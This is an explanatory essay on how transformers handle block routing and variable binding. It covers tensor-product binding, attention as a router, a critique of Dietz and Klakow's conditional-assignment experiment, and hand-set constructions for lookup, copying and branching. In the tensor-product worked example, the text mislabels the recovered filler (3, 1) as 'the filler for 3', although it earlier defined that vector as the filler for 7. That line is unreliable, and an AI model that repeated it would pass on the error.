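# Can transformers emulate explicit block routing and variable binding, and where does the emulation break down?

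## What are block routing and variable binding, and what does a transformer have in their place?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes information between the vectors and then transforms each vector separately. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, stores a value under a name, copies it elsewhere, and tests a condition to decide what to copy. Since at least the late 1980s, researchers have argued over whether neural networks need special parts for such operations. Transformers have no such parts but still write working programs.

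Consider five lines of Python:

```
a = 7
b = a
a = 2
c = b if a < 5 else 0
print(c)
```

The program prints 7. A conventional computer gives each variable a numbered place in memory, called its address, such as 100 for a, 101 for b and 102 for c. Line 1 writes 7 at address 100. Line 2 copies the value at 100 to 101. Line 3 replaces the 7 at 100 with 2 and leaves the copy at 101 unchanged. For line 4, the processor loads the value at 100, compares it with 5, and executes a conditional jump, an instruction that sends it to one of two places in the program depending on the comparison. Since 2 is less than 5, the processor copies the value at 101 to 102 and skips the instruction that would have written 0. Line 5 prints the value at 102. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) points out that this design keeps the mechanism separate from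 the values, so the same instructions work for any number.

A wrong answer can also help identify the error. A system that still used the old value of `a` on line 4 would compare 7 with 5 and print 0. One that treated `b` as a second name for `a` rather than a copy would print 2.

A block is a fixed-size chunk of a network's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that holds one object or one variable's value. For example, *Block-Operations* (Dietz and Klakow, 2024) treats a layer of 30 neurons as 3 blocks of 10. Block routing means moving a block unchanged to a destination chosen from the input. The block must stay unchanged because a later part of the network that has learned the usual code for 7 would misread a 7 copied in a different code. The choice must depend on the input because a copy that always runs between the same two places is just wiring, whereas line 4 of the example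 copies b only because a is small. Dietz and Klakow accordingly require that a module can make any output block a copy of any input block, and that it decides which to copy from its inputs.

Variable binding associates a name with a value so that a later step can look up the value by name, as line 1 does. Rebinding gives the name a new value, as on line 3, and later steps must ignore the old one. Dereferencing means following a chain of assignments to its end, and each step is one hop. In Wu and colleagues' example, the chain w = j, j = k, k = 2 takes three hops from w to 2.

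### The binding problem

Neural networks have trouble with binding for a reason that predates transformers. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, divide the problem into forming separate objects from raw input (segregation), keeping them separate inside the network (representation), and combining them in new ways (composition). They illustrate the representation problem with a picture of a red apple and a green pear. Suppose a network has one feature each for red, green, apple and pear, and adds up the features present. A picture of a green apple and a red pear then produces the same vector as the original picture, because the sum does not record which color went with which fruit. The neuroscience literature calls this the superposition catastrophe. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of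 Artificial Neural Networks*, note that adding word vectors likewise gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code.

One fix is to give every combination its own feature, such as red-apple or green-apple. With 1,000 words and 20 grammatical roles, that takes 20,000 features instead of 1,020. The features for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object also have nothing in common, so what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other.

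Blocks are a second way to remove the ambiguity, and they work well. With red, apple, green and pear in four blocks in a fixed order, [red, apple, green, pear] and [red, pear, green, apple] are different lists. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, called such dedicated regions registers. He thought them unnatural in neural networks because he saw the strength of these networks in spreading every piece of information over many units, and he wanted to spread out the variable as well as its value.

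His construction gives each value a filler vector $f$ and each variable a role vector $r$, multiplies every entry of the one by every entry of the other, and sums the resulting tables over all the bindings: $\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$. Take the state after line 3, where a holds 2 and b holds 7. Let the filler for 2 be (1, 2), the filler for 7 be (3, 1), the role for a be (1, 1) and the role for b be (1, −1). Then

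$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the fillers alone gives (4, 3) regardless of which variable holds which number, but swapping the values would change the table's rows to (4, 2) and (3, −1). Looking up a means multiplying the table by a's role vector and dividing by that vector's squared length, 2. The result is ((4 − 2)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2), the filler for 2. The same step with b's role vector returns (3, 1), the filler for 3.

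Multiplying by the role vector works here because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If they were not, the result would mix the two fillers. An exact lookup still exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but it has to multiply the table by a different vector, one that is perpendicular to every role except the one it looks up. Meeting that condition with n role vectors requires at least n numbers in each. Greff and colleagues note that if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler lands in its own column and the tensor product turns back into slots. Blocks are therefore the special case in which the roles do not overlap.

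Representing structure as a sum of filler–role products was long a proposal for how to build a network. McCoy and colleagues found that such sums, followed by one linear transformation, closely approximate the internal vectors of seven existing language models that were not built this way. In the model they studied most, they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the object's role, and the model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

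### Inside a transformer layer

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives the architecture in a few equations. Each position $i$ in the input sequence holds a vector $z_i$ of $d$ numbers, which starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. Without the position vector, the `a` on line 1 and the `a` on line 3 would enter the first layer as identical vectors.

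An attention head has three learned matrices, which turn every $z_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well position $i$'s query matches position $j$'s key. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output is a blend of the three values. If the first score is 10 instead, its weight exceeds 0.9999, and the output is for most purposes a copy of the first value. In a language model, the head reads only from the current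 and earlier positions, because the model sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every later position $j$.

The layer adds the outputs of its heads to $z_i$. The feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. It multiplies $z_i$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds a second constant vector. The layer adds this result to $z_i$ too.

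*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the running sum at each position, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Information stays there until a later layer cancels it. A single head usually handles a small part of the vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or tens of thousands, so different heads can write to different parts without interfering. The paper also stresses that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, because queries and keys determine the source and the value matrix determines the content. Together, these properties provide most of what a router needs.

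Wu and colleagues therefore compare the residual stream to addressable memory, but the comparison only partly holds. A query finds its target by content, which is more like searching for a name than going to address 100. Line 3 also leaves the earlier assignment in the sequence, so a query for a matches both a = 7 and a = 2, and the model needs another way to select the later one.

### Attention compared with an explicit router

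Greff and colleagues object that in regular networks the architecture and the weights determine the routing, and that training fixes both. This objection applies only partly to attention, because its matrices are fixed but its weights $\alpha_{ij}$ change with every input. Their survey counts self-attention models among the slot-based answers to the binding problem. Attention still differs from explicit routing, but by less than regular networks do.

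An explicit router such as Dietz and Klakow's Multiplexer computes its copying weights with a feed-forward network that takes all the blocks as input, so whether it copies block 1 can depend on any combination of features of blocks 2, 3 and 4. In attention, the score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$. The other positions affect the weights only through the softmax's shared denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two weights. That ratio, $\alpha_{ij}/\alpha_{im}=e^{s_{ij}-s_{im}}$, therefore depends only on $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_m$.

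Pairwise scoring could cause trouble on line 4, where the position that computes c must choose between b and 0 depending on a. A head that scores b's position against c's position can't use a's value unless one of the two vectors contains it. Dietz and Klakow conclude that it is difficult for transformers to learn routing that depends on more than two features, especially conditional statements. This difficulty applies fully only within a single layer. In a deeper model, an earlier layer can fetch a's value and add it to the vector at c's position, where the next layer's query can use it. The pairwise restriction then requires more layers, and the number needed can be calculated.

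### Activation patching

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but the model's answer may not depend on what the head read. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting a single activation with the saved one, and measuring how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this over layers and positions maps where the model carries the landmark. To study variable binding, Wu and colleagues change the number at the end of an assignment chain, and a patch succeeds if the model outputs the new number. Patching from a working run into a corrupted one finds activations that suffice to restore the behaviour, while the reverse finds activations that are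 necessary for it, and the two can disagree. If two heads must both work, restoring either alone achieves nothing, and if one head is a backup for the other, breaking either alone may do little damage.

Results hold only for the kind of prompts used, and patching itself can distort them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched states often fall outside the range the network produces by itself, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models and showed that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a route the model never uses on natural text. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was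 about 30% on one grammar task, but only for an optimised search that Liu and Chen had excluded from the main signal. Plain patching is probably trustworthy in the small models that most of this research uses, although checking neuron ranges can miss a false route whose neurons all stay within range.

### Represent, learn, generalise, and at what price

"Transformers can bind variables" may mean that some setting of the weights does it, that training finds such a setting, or that the trained model stays correct outside its training range, for instance on longer programs. People often conflate these claims. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. The latter tend to rely on hand-set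 weights, which training is not guaranteed to find.

The function FIRST, which returns the first symbol of the input, is about the simplest routing task there is. Yang and colleagues give an attention layer that computes it, but *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that it is unlearnable for long enough inputs. The theorem does not rule out learning it on short ones. A randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any one symbol leaves the output unchanged. FIRST has no such input, because flipping the first symbol always changes the answer. For graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path links two nodes, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that the mix of training examples determines whether a model learns the real algorithm or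 a shortcut. When graphs within the model's capacity dominate the training set, the model learns the algorithm and generalises to a kind of graph that was absent from training.

Each version of the claim also needs a price. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list the resources that theorists count:

- layers, each of which allows one more round of moving information between positions;
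- attention heads, which set how many different lookups one layer can make at once;
- width, the length $d$ of the vector at each position, which limits how many blocks fit there;
- precision, the number of bits in each number, which theorists often let grow with the logarithm of the input length;
- written-out tokens, or chain of thought: intermediate text that the model produces and can then read back, so that it gets more passes through the same layers. Answering without any is a single forward pass.

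When somebody sets the weights by hand, those five are the only requirements. Training adds sample complexity, the number of examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Built-in routers are supposed to reduce this number. A module that copies blocks by design has an inductive bias towards solutions that copy, so it may need fewer examples to find one than a transformer that could represent the same solution but has no particular bias towards it.

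## What did the experiment that raised the doubt find?

Dietz and Klakow built a router, trained both it and a transformer on conditional assignments like line 4 of the Python example, and concluded that existing attention mechanisms cannot efficiently emulate the router. The transformer was a side comparison. They designed the router to replace the plain feed-forward network, whose weights must both move and transform information.

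Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found evidence of this problem in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, each modulo 100. One adder could compute both sums. To test whether the networks had learned one adder or two, they froze the weights, identified those needed for the first sum, and deleted them. The feed-forward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, so it had learned addition twice.

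Dietz and Klakow therefore added a separate mechanism for moving blocks. They hypothesised that if the parts of a network can easily pass blocks to one another, they will develop a common code without having to share weights.

### How the router works

The Multiplexer takes M blocks and returns N blocks. Its feed-forward network F turns the M input blocks into a table of M × N scores, and a softmax over each column gives the weights with which one output block averages the inputs:

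$$y_n=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{mn}\,x_m,\qquad w_{mn}=\frac{e^{F_{mn}}}{\sum_{k} e^{F_{kn}}}.$$

The formula has the same shape as attention, except that every score depends on all the blocks.

The second module makes new content from the Multiplexer's output and the original blocks. For each place, a feed-forward network generates a new block $h_n$, and a gate $g_n$ between 0 and 1 mixes it with the old block $y_n$: $o_n=(1-g_n)\,y_n+g_n\,h_n$. A gate near 0 leaves the old block almost unchanged, and a gate near 1 almost fully replaces it. The Neural Data Router, a transformer with added copy gates, uses a similar mix. Dietz and Klakow stack several pairs of these modules and call the result an SMFR.

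### The conditional assignment task

The state consists of five variables, A to E. Each holds a digit, encoded as a block of ten numbers with a single 1 and nine 0s. The rule changes only E, setting it to A + 1 if C is greater than D and to B + 1 otherwise. For instance, if A = 3, B = 5, C = 7, D = 2 and E = 0, E becomes 4. The task uses five permutations of the variables, so another version might change B after comparing E with A.

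An SMFR can do this in an obvious way. The Multiplexer keeps the first four blocks in place and, because C is greater than D, copies A's block into the fifth. The gated module then replaces the 3 in that block with a 4. Dietz and Klakow inspected the routing weights of trained SMFRs and found that the models could pass the unaffected blocks through and alter only the one that had to change.

In training, the networks always applied the rule twice. In the tests, they applied it 4, 6 and 8 times for the even score and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 times for the odd score. The models had roughly 20,000 to 500,000 parameters. Each cell below gives the even score and then the odd score. The first column averages the five best models of each type, and the others average all models in a size class.

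| Model | Five best | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.000 / 0.187 | 1.000 / 0.241 | 0.989 / 0.249 | 0.891 / 0.164 |
| Transformer | 0.984 / 0.099 | 0.967 / 0.159 | 0.801 / 0.081 | 0.675 / 0.393 |
| SMFR | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.954 / 0.900 | 0.966 / 0.951 | 0.812 / 0.229 |

Every SMFR with a stack depth between 1 and 5 reached 100% on all iteration counts, whatever its other settings, so the perfect score does not come from selecting the best models. Dietz and Klakow concluded that the SMFR had learned the rule and that the other two types had learned only a heuristic.

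These inputs suit the SMFR because each variable arrives in its own block. So Dietz and Klakow also scrambled all the numbers in the state, across block boundaries, with one fixed permutation before every iteration. The feed-forward networks' scores did not change, since the order of inputs makes no difference to such a network. The SMFRs lost some accuracy on odd counts but stayed ahead of the feed-forward networks on average, and 1 of 30 trials was still perfect. So a router can sort its own input into blocks, but it rarely does so perfectly.

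### Double addition and cut-up digits

Dietz and Klakow adapted the two-sums task to single digits. The network receives two pairs and returns the sum of one of them, modulo 10. In training, the first pair covers all digits, but the second always has one number between 0 and 4 and the other between 5 and 9. A network with a single adder would still handle the combinations missing from training.

Feed-forward networks of every size scored 0.0 on the pairs held out of training, which is worse than guessing, because the correct answers never appeared in training with the same first number. If the first number is 3, for example, training pairs it only with 5 to 9, which give the answers 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2. The held-out partners, 0 to 4, need the answers 3 to 7. SMFRs averaged 0.205, and 25 of 240 trials reached 100%. Among SMFRs with stack depth 1, a width of at least 8 blocks and the ordinary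 softmax, 9 of 12 trials reached 100%.

One of the successful networks gave each of the two digits a weight of 0.5 and put their average into one block, instead of copying them into two places. The average still shows which two digits went in, and their order doesn't affect the sum. This is not block routing in the strict sense, because neither block arrives unchanged. Seven of the 25 perfect trials used a variant that has to pick a single source, so plain copying can also work, though less often.

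Dietz and Klakow did not test a transformer on double addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) has since reported a small transformer that handles unfamiliar combinations by composing two modules it had learned independently, one for variable assignment and one for modular addition. This shows that a transformer can learn to reuse modules in this way, but because the task is different, it does not settle which model would do better on double addition.

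A related test measured forgetting. The networks first learned multiplication on restricted digits and addition on all digits, and then the restriction moved from multiplication to addition. When it moved at 70% accuracy, SMFRs kept 0.142 accuracy on the data they no longer saw, compared with 0.032 for feed-forward networks. When it moved at 100% accuracy, the gap was smaller, with 0.434 for SMFRs and 0.350 for feed-forward networks, and the largest feed-forward networks slightly outperformed the largest SMFRs.

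The most realistic test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Dietz and Klakow cut each image into four strips, put the strips in one of eight orders, and left one digit out of training for each order in the test set. All models had about 4 million parameters.

| Model | After 25,000 steps | After 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Transformer | 0.975 | 0.977 |
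| SMFR | 0.945 | 0.985 |

The transformer was far ahead early and then stalled. It seems to have averaged the four strips, which gives the same result in any order, and learned to recognize digits from the blurred average. The better SMFRs learned to put the strips back in order first, and they kept improving after their training accuracy reached 100%. An SMFR that was pushed toward the right order during its first 300 steps reached 0.984 by step 25,000. So the router's main difficulty is finding the routing, and a transformer may be the better choice when training is short.

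### Do pairwise comparisons explain the transformer's failure?

Dietz and Klakow blame attention's pairwise scoring, because their rule requires looking at all the variables together. They did not run an experiment that isolates this cause, and their own results are evidence against it.

To be right after two iterations, a network has to branch on C > D twice. The best transformers scored 98.4% over four, six and eight iterations. If pairwise scoring had kept them from using the condition, they would have failed on these even counts too. The feed-forward network also dropped to 0.187 on odd counts, although it reads every variable at once and so has no pairwise restriction. The odd failures probably come from something the two architectures share.

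The rule is also easier to implement than it sounds, because a transformer can compare C with D in one layer and select one of the two blocks in a later layer. A small transformer with hand-set weights applies exactly this rule. A single attention layer has provable limits, but the transformers in this experiment had up to six encoder layers and six decoder layers.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on rows of cells holding 0s and 1s, where each cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the cell and its two neighbours are 1. Knowing any two of the three cells tells you nothing about the answer. The transformers learned the rule, and in 47 of 60 long training runs they recovered the output for a three-cell pattern whose result Gray had hidden from them. Gray also shows how a single attention-plus-MLP block can compute any rule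 on three binary cells. Attention brings the neighbours' values to one position, and the MLP combines them. The experiment rules out the idea that pairwise scoring limits the whole network to functions of two features. It does not test whether a model can use several features to choose a source, because the sources are always the same two neighbours.

### The halfway state that nobody checked

Another explanation fits both the even and the odd scores, though it is an inference from the set-up that Dietz and Klakow do not discuss. If T is the rule and f is what the network computes in one iteration, the network is trained to make f(f(x)) equal T(T(x)). The loss does not directly constrain f(x), the state halfway.

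A simpler rule, "add 1 to a digit, modulo 10", adds 2 when applied twice. A network that adds 6 each time fits every training example, because 6 + 6 = 12, which is 2 modulo 10. After four iterations it has added 24, which is 4 modulo 10 and also correct. After one iteration it has added 6 instead of 1, and after three, 8 instead of 3. It would score 1.000 on even counts and 0.000 on odd ones. Exactly six functions on the ten digits add 2 when applied twice. One is "add 1", and the other five are wrong on every digit at every odd count.

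Real networks have far more freedom than that, since their halfway output is a list of real numbers that don't have to represent digits. The general problem is called finding a functional square root. *Analytical and Numerical Approaches for Finding Functional Iterates and Roots* (2025) describes a numerical method for this problem, and the function it finds depends strongly on the starting guess.

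This also changes what the even scores mean. A network that has learned the two-step map exactly gets eight iterations right by applying it four times, and the state between applications is always an ordinary set of digits. That is much easier than most length generalisation. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the word "heuristic", because a rough approximation would accumulate errors over four rounds, and the best feed-forward networks made none. They seem to have learned the two-step rule perfectly and to have gone through a halfway state that nobody could read.

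The SMFR was trained with the same loss and had the same freedom, so its 1.000 on odd counts is a real result. It probably did well because copying is easy for it. A, B, C and D pass through both iterations unchanged, so they are still digits at the halfway point, and E is likely to be one as well. This is a useful inductive bias towards keeping one code from step to step, but the experiment provides little evidence about branching on several features, which is a separate ability.

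Researchers have since found the same ambiguity in looped transformers, which apply one set of layers repeatedly. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained such models to walk eight steps along a graph and graded only the final answer. In a single model, some walks advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. Grading the steps removes the ambiguity. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, trained a looped model to follow chains such as "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve", with a label for each loop. After 1,000 more training steps without those labels, 625 of 640 halfway states were still correct. Extra loops continued the chain in 357 of 384 cases.

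The closest parallel is in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026). A model always trained with two loops performed worse at other loop counts. A model trained with counts drawn from 2, 3 and 4 matched the first model's quality and could run at any of those counts, and beyond them, without losing quality.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Its looped models followed a path through a shuffled list of links, and the intermediate nodes became readable one after another without being labelled as intermediate steps. But the training questions asked for every distance from 1 to 15 steps, so each intermediate node was also the correct answer to another question. Dietz and Klakow's training had no such questions.

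### Model size, width and selection

The transformers may also have been limited by very short token vectors. Dietz and Klakow do not state the width of these vectors, but their blocks have ten numbers each. With ten-number tokens and the layer counts and feed-forward sizes they list, an encoder–decoder transformer would have between about 18,000 and 513,000 parameters, which is close to the range they report. The match is not conclusive, because they also list four and eight attention heads, and standard implementations need a width divisible by the number of heads, which ten is not. For comparison, the default width in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is 512.

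If the width was ten, a single digit filled the whole vector. E's position would then have to fit the comparison's result, the position information and the new value into the same ten numbers. The SMFRs kept six to ten blocks between their modules, or 60 to 100 numbers, and their routing networks took all of them as input. Narrow vectors could explain why the best transformers fell slightly short on even counts when the other two types did not. They are unlikely to explain the results on odd counts, where the feed-forward networks failed without being limited to narrow vectors.

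Small transformers did better on odd counts than large ones, 0.393 against 0.159. Dietz and Klakow attribute this to overfitting and conjecture that large networks use their spare parameters to learn extensive statistical mappings. The results are too irregular to support that explanation. Medium-sized transformers did worst of all, feed-forward networks did worst when they were small, and small SMFRs scored below small transformers. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that more data and larger models made standard networks better at recombining what they had learned, so the conjecture does not hold as a general rule.

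The size pattern also matters because Dietz and Klakow chose the five best models by their accuracy at four iterations, an even count. For transformers, this favours the large models, which did worse on odd counts.

### What a fair rematch would vary

The easiest change is to the training counts. Every architecture could be trained on one, two and three iterations and tested on four to nine, alongside a copy of the original experiment with two iterations only. The transformers should recover on odd counts if the halfway state is the problem, and stay behind if pairwise scoring is. But mixing counts doesn't always help. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) found that random loop counts made results steadier across training runs on four tasks, but on a copying task the accuracy at the best loop count fell from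 68.7% to 55.9%.

A separate experiment should test the pairwise explanation by increasing the condition from one variable to four while keeping the number of layers fixed. If the explanation is right, accuracy should drop as the condition gets longer and recover when layers are added. Token width should also vary while the parameter count stays fixed, for example with 10, 64 and 256 numbers per token.

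Each architecture also needs its own learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Dietz and Klakow used 0.0003 for everything. In Sesodia and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary 32-layer transformer failed in all five runs at 0.001 and succeeded in four of five at 0.0003, while a looped model of the same effective depth succeeded in every run at both rates. Someone who tried only the higher rate would have concluded that the ordinary transformer could not learn the task. Finally, the best models should be chosen using a mix of odd and even counts that the final test leaves out, and the transformer should get the scrambled inputs too.

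## How can attention copy a block, look up a variable and branch on a condition?

Retraining would show what a transformer learns. It is easier to determine whether any setting of the weights applies the A-to-E rule, because we can choose the weights by hand and check the result on paper. The rule needs a lookup, a copy, a branch and an overwrite. Most of these parts come from a paper by Yang and colleagues that collects such constructions. The versions here ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers.

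### Looking up a value by its key

Softmax never gives one position all of the weight, so a lookup is only as good as the margin by which the right key wins. Suppose the right key's score $s_*$ beats each of the other $n-1$ scores by at least $g$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_*}$ gives

$$\alpha_*=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *}e^{-(s_*-s_j)}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}.$$

With 1,000 positions, guaranteeing the right one at least 99% of the weight requires $(n-1)e^{-g}$ to be at most 1/99, so the gap $g$ must be at least $\ln(999\times 99)\approx 11.5$. A gap of 5 gives the right position over 99% of the weight when there is only one other position, but can leave it with as little as 13% when there are 999 others. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so ten times as many positions raise it by about 2.3.

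A head creates the gap by scaling its query matrix. If every name has a one-hot code, the query for `a` scores 1 against the key for `a` and 0 against every other key, and multiplying the query matrix by 11.5 raises the 1 to 11.5. One-hot codes for N names need N numbers each, but Yang and colleagues list shorter codes. Random vectors with $m$ entries of $\pm1/\sqrt m$ are almost perpendicular to one another, and $m$ has to grow only with the logarithm of N. The gap before scaling is then a little under 1, so the query matrix needs a larger multiplier.

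Looking up a position takes even less width. To read from position $q$, a head can use the query $(q, 1)$ and give each position $j$ the key $(2j, -j^2)$. The score is $2qj-j^2$, which is highest at $j=q$. For $q=3$, the first five positions score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Two numbers are enough for an input of any length, but they grow with the square of the length, so this code needs more numerical precision for longer inputs.

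Even a good lookup returns a slightly inexact block, because a little of every other value leaks in. If the entries of the block are all 0 or 1, the next MLP can remove this error and recover the block exactly. Yang and colleagues show that a gap of $\ln(8N)$, or about 9 for 1,000 positions, keeps every entry within 1/4 of its true value. The MLP then computes $2\,\text{ReLU}(c-\tfrac14)-2\,\text{ReLU}(c-\tfrac34)$ for each entry $c$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This turns values up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and values of at least 3/4 into exactly 1.

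### Copying a block

Copying by position is a lookup whose address is known in advance. For example, position $i$ can copy its left neighbour with the query $(i-1, 1)$. The value matrix should put the copy into spare entries of the vector, because adding it to the token's own code would bring back the superposition catastrophe. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) get the same separation without reserving entries. They multiply the copied code by a random matrix, which in a wide enough vector gives a new code nearly perpendicular to all the old ones.

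Copying by content takes two layers. It relies on an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the sequence `a 7 b 3 a`, where the last token is a query for the value of `a`, the head finds the first `a` and copies `7`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 7 | b | 3 | a |
| Predecessor, written by layer 1 | none | a | 7 | b | 3 |
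| Score for position 5's query in layer 2 | 0 | g | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One head per layer is enough for this lookup. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies the preceding token into spare entries of each position's vector, so position 2 holds both its own token, 7, and the `a` that came before it. In layer 2, position 5 uses its own token, `a`, as the query, and the keys are the preceding tokens stored in layer 1. Only position 2 matches, so the head copies the 7 from there to position 5.

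The first layer is harder to skip. Before it runs, the vector at position 2 contains no information that `a` is to its left. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer would have to grow with the input to solve the task. Bietti and colleagues also found a difference in trained models, using generated text in which certain trigger characters always had the same successor within one sequence but a different one in the next. Two-layer transformers predicted that successor over 99% of the time when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached about 55%.

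*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second way to wire the same head. At the querying token, position 5, the first layer finds the earlier `a` and writes down that token's position, 1. The second layer turns this into a query for position 2. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition, because one layer's output shapes the next layer's query. The first version is K-composition, because the output shapes the next layer's keys instead. Q-composition will later let a condition control where a head reads.

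These heads also exist in large language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies them by their behavior rather than their wiring. Each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and makes that token more likely to come next. But not all copying in these models is verbatim. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a parallel set of heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy each word as a unit. With the token-level heads disabled, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Strict block routing would need the token-level heads.

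In all of these cases the destination determines which source it reads from. Sometimes the source needs to determine the destination instead, as when a program writes to an address it has just computed. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that one attention layer can do this. Each position writes its messages together with their addresses, and queries for its own address. If several messages go to the same position, the head returns their average, so each sender writes several copies of each message, placed so that the receiver can still separate the messages. This requires vectors with on the order of $s^4\beta\log N$ entries for $N$ positions that each send and receive at most $s$ messages of length $\beta$. The proof allows arbitrary query, key and value functions and an arbitrary MLP, so it shows how much information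 attention can move but not how hard those functions would be to compute.

### Choosing between two blocks

Branching on a condition needs the MLP. Bietti and colleagues point out that a weight matrix always maps the sum of two codes to the sum of their separate outputs, so it can't produce an output specific to their combination, as "take x if the condition holds" requires.

Yang and colleagues build the branch from two ReLU units. Let $p$ be 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false, and let $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1:

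$$\text{if}(p,x,y)=\text{ReLU}(x+p-1)+\text{ReLU}(y-p).$$

For $p=1$, the first unit gives $x$ and the second gives $\text{ReLU}(y-1)=0$. For $p=0$, the first gives $\text{ReLU}(x-1)=0$ and the second gives $y$. The condition shifts the unwanted value to zero or below, so ReLU outputs 0. One-hot blocks already meet the range requirement, and a block of ten numbers needs 20 units, two per number. If digits are stored as plain numbers up to 9, the shift must also be 9, which gives $\text{ReLU}(x+9p-9)+\text{ReLU}(y-9p)$. With $x=3$ and $y=5$, this gives 3 for $p=1$ and 5 for $p=0$.

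The condition has to be clean. At $p=0.5$, the same formula returns 0.5, which is neither of the two values nor anything between them. Comparisons can produce unclean conditions, because an MLP computes continuous functions and a true step from 0 to 1 is not continuous. Whole numbers avoid the problem. The expression

$$p=\text{ReLU}(C-D)-\text{ReLU}(C-D-1)$$

is exactly 1 if C exceeds D by 1 or more and exactly 0 otherwise, and whole numbers never fall into the ramp between.

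### Replacing an old value

Layers add to the residual stream, so writing a new value leaves the old one in place. If block E holds a one-hot 0 and a layer adds a one-hot 4, the block has a 1 in two places. To replace the old value, the layer must also subtract it. One ReLU unit per entry can do this if the entries are never negative, and entries of either sign need two. Elhage and colleagues found hints that trained models do something similar. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which would remove what they read.

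Subtraction works only if the old value is in the vector that the layer is updating. In the five-line Python program, `a = 7` on line 1 and `a = 2` on line 3 are at different positions, so the new value needs a higher attention score than the old one. Yang and colleagues add a small bonus to each score, with larger bonuses for later positions.

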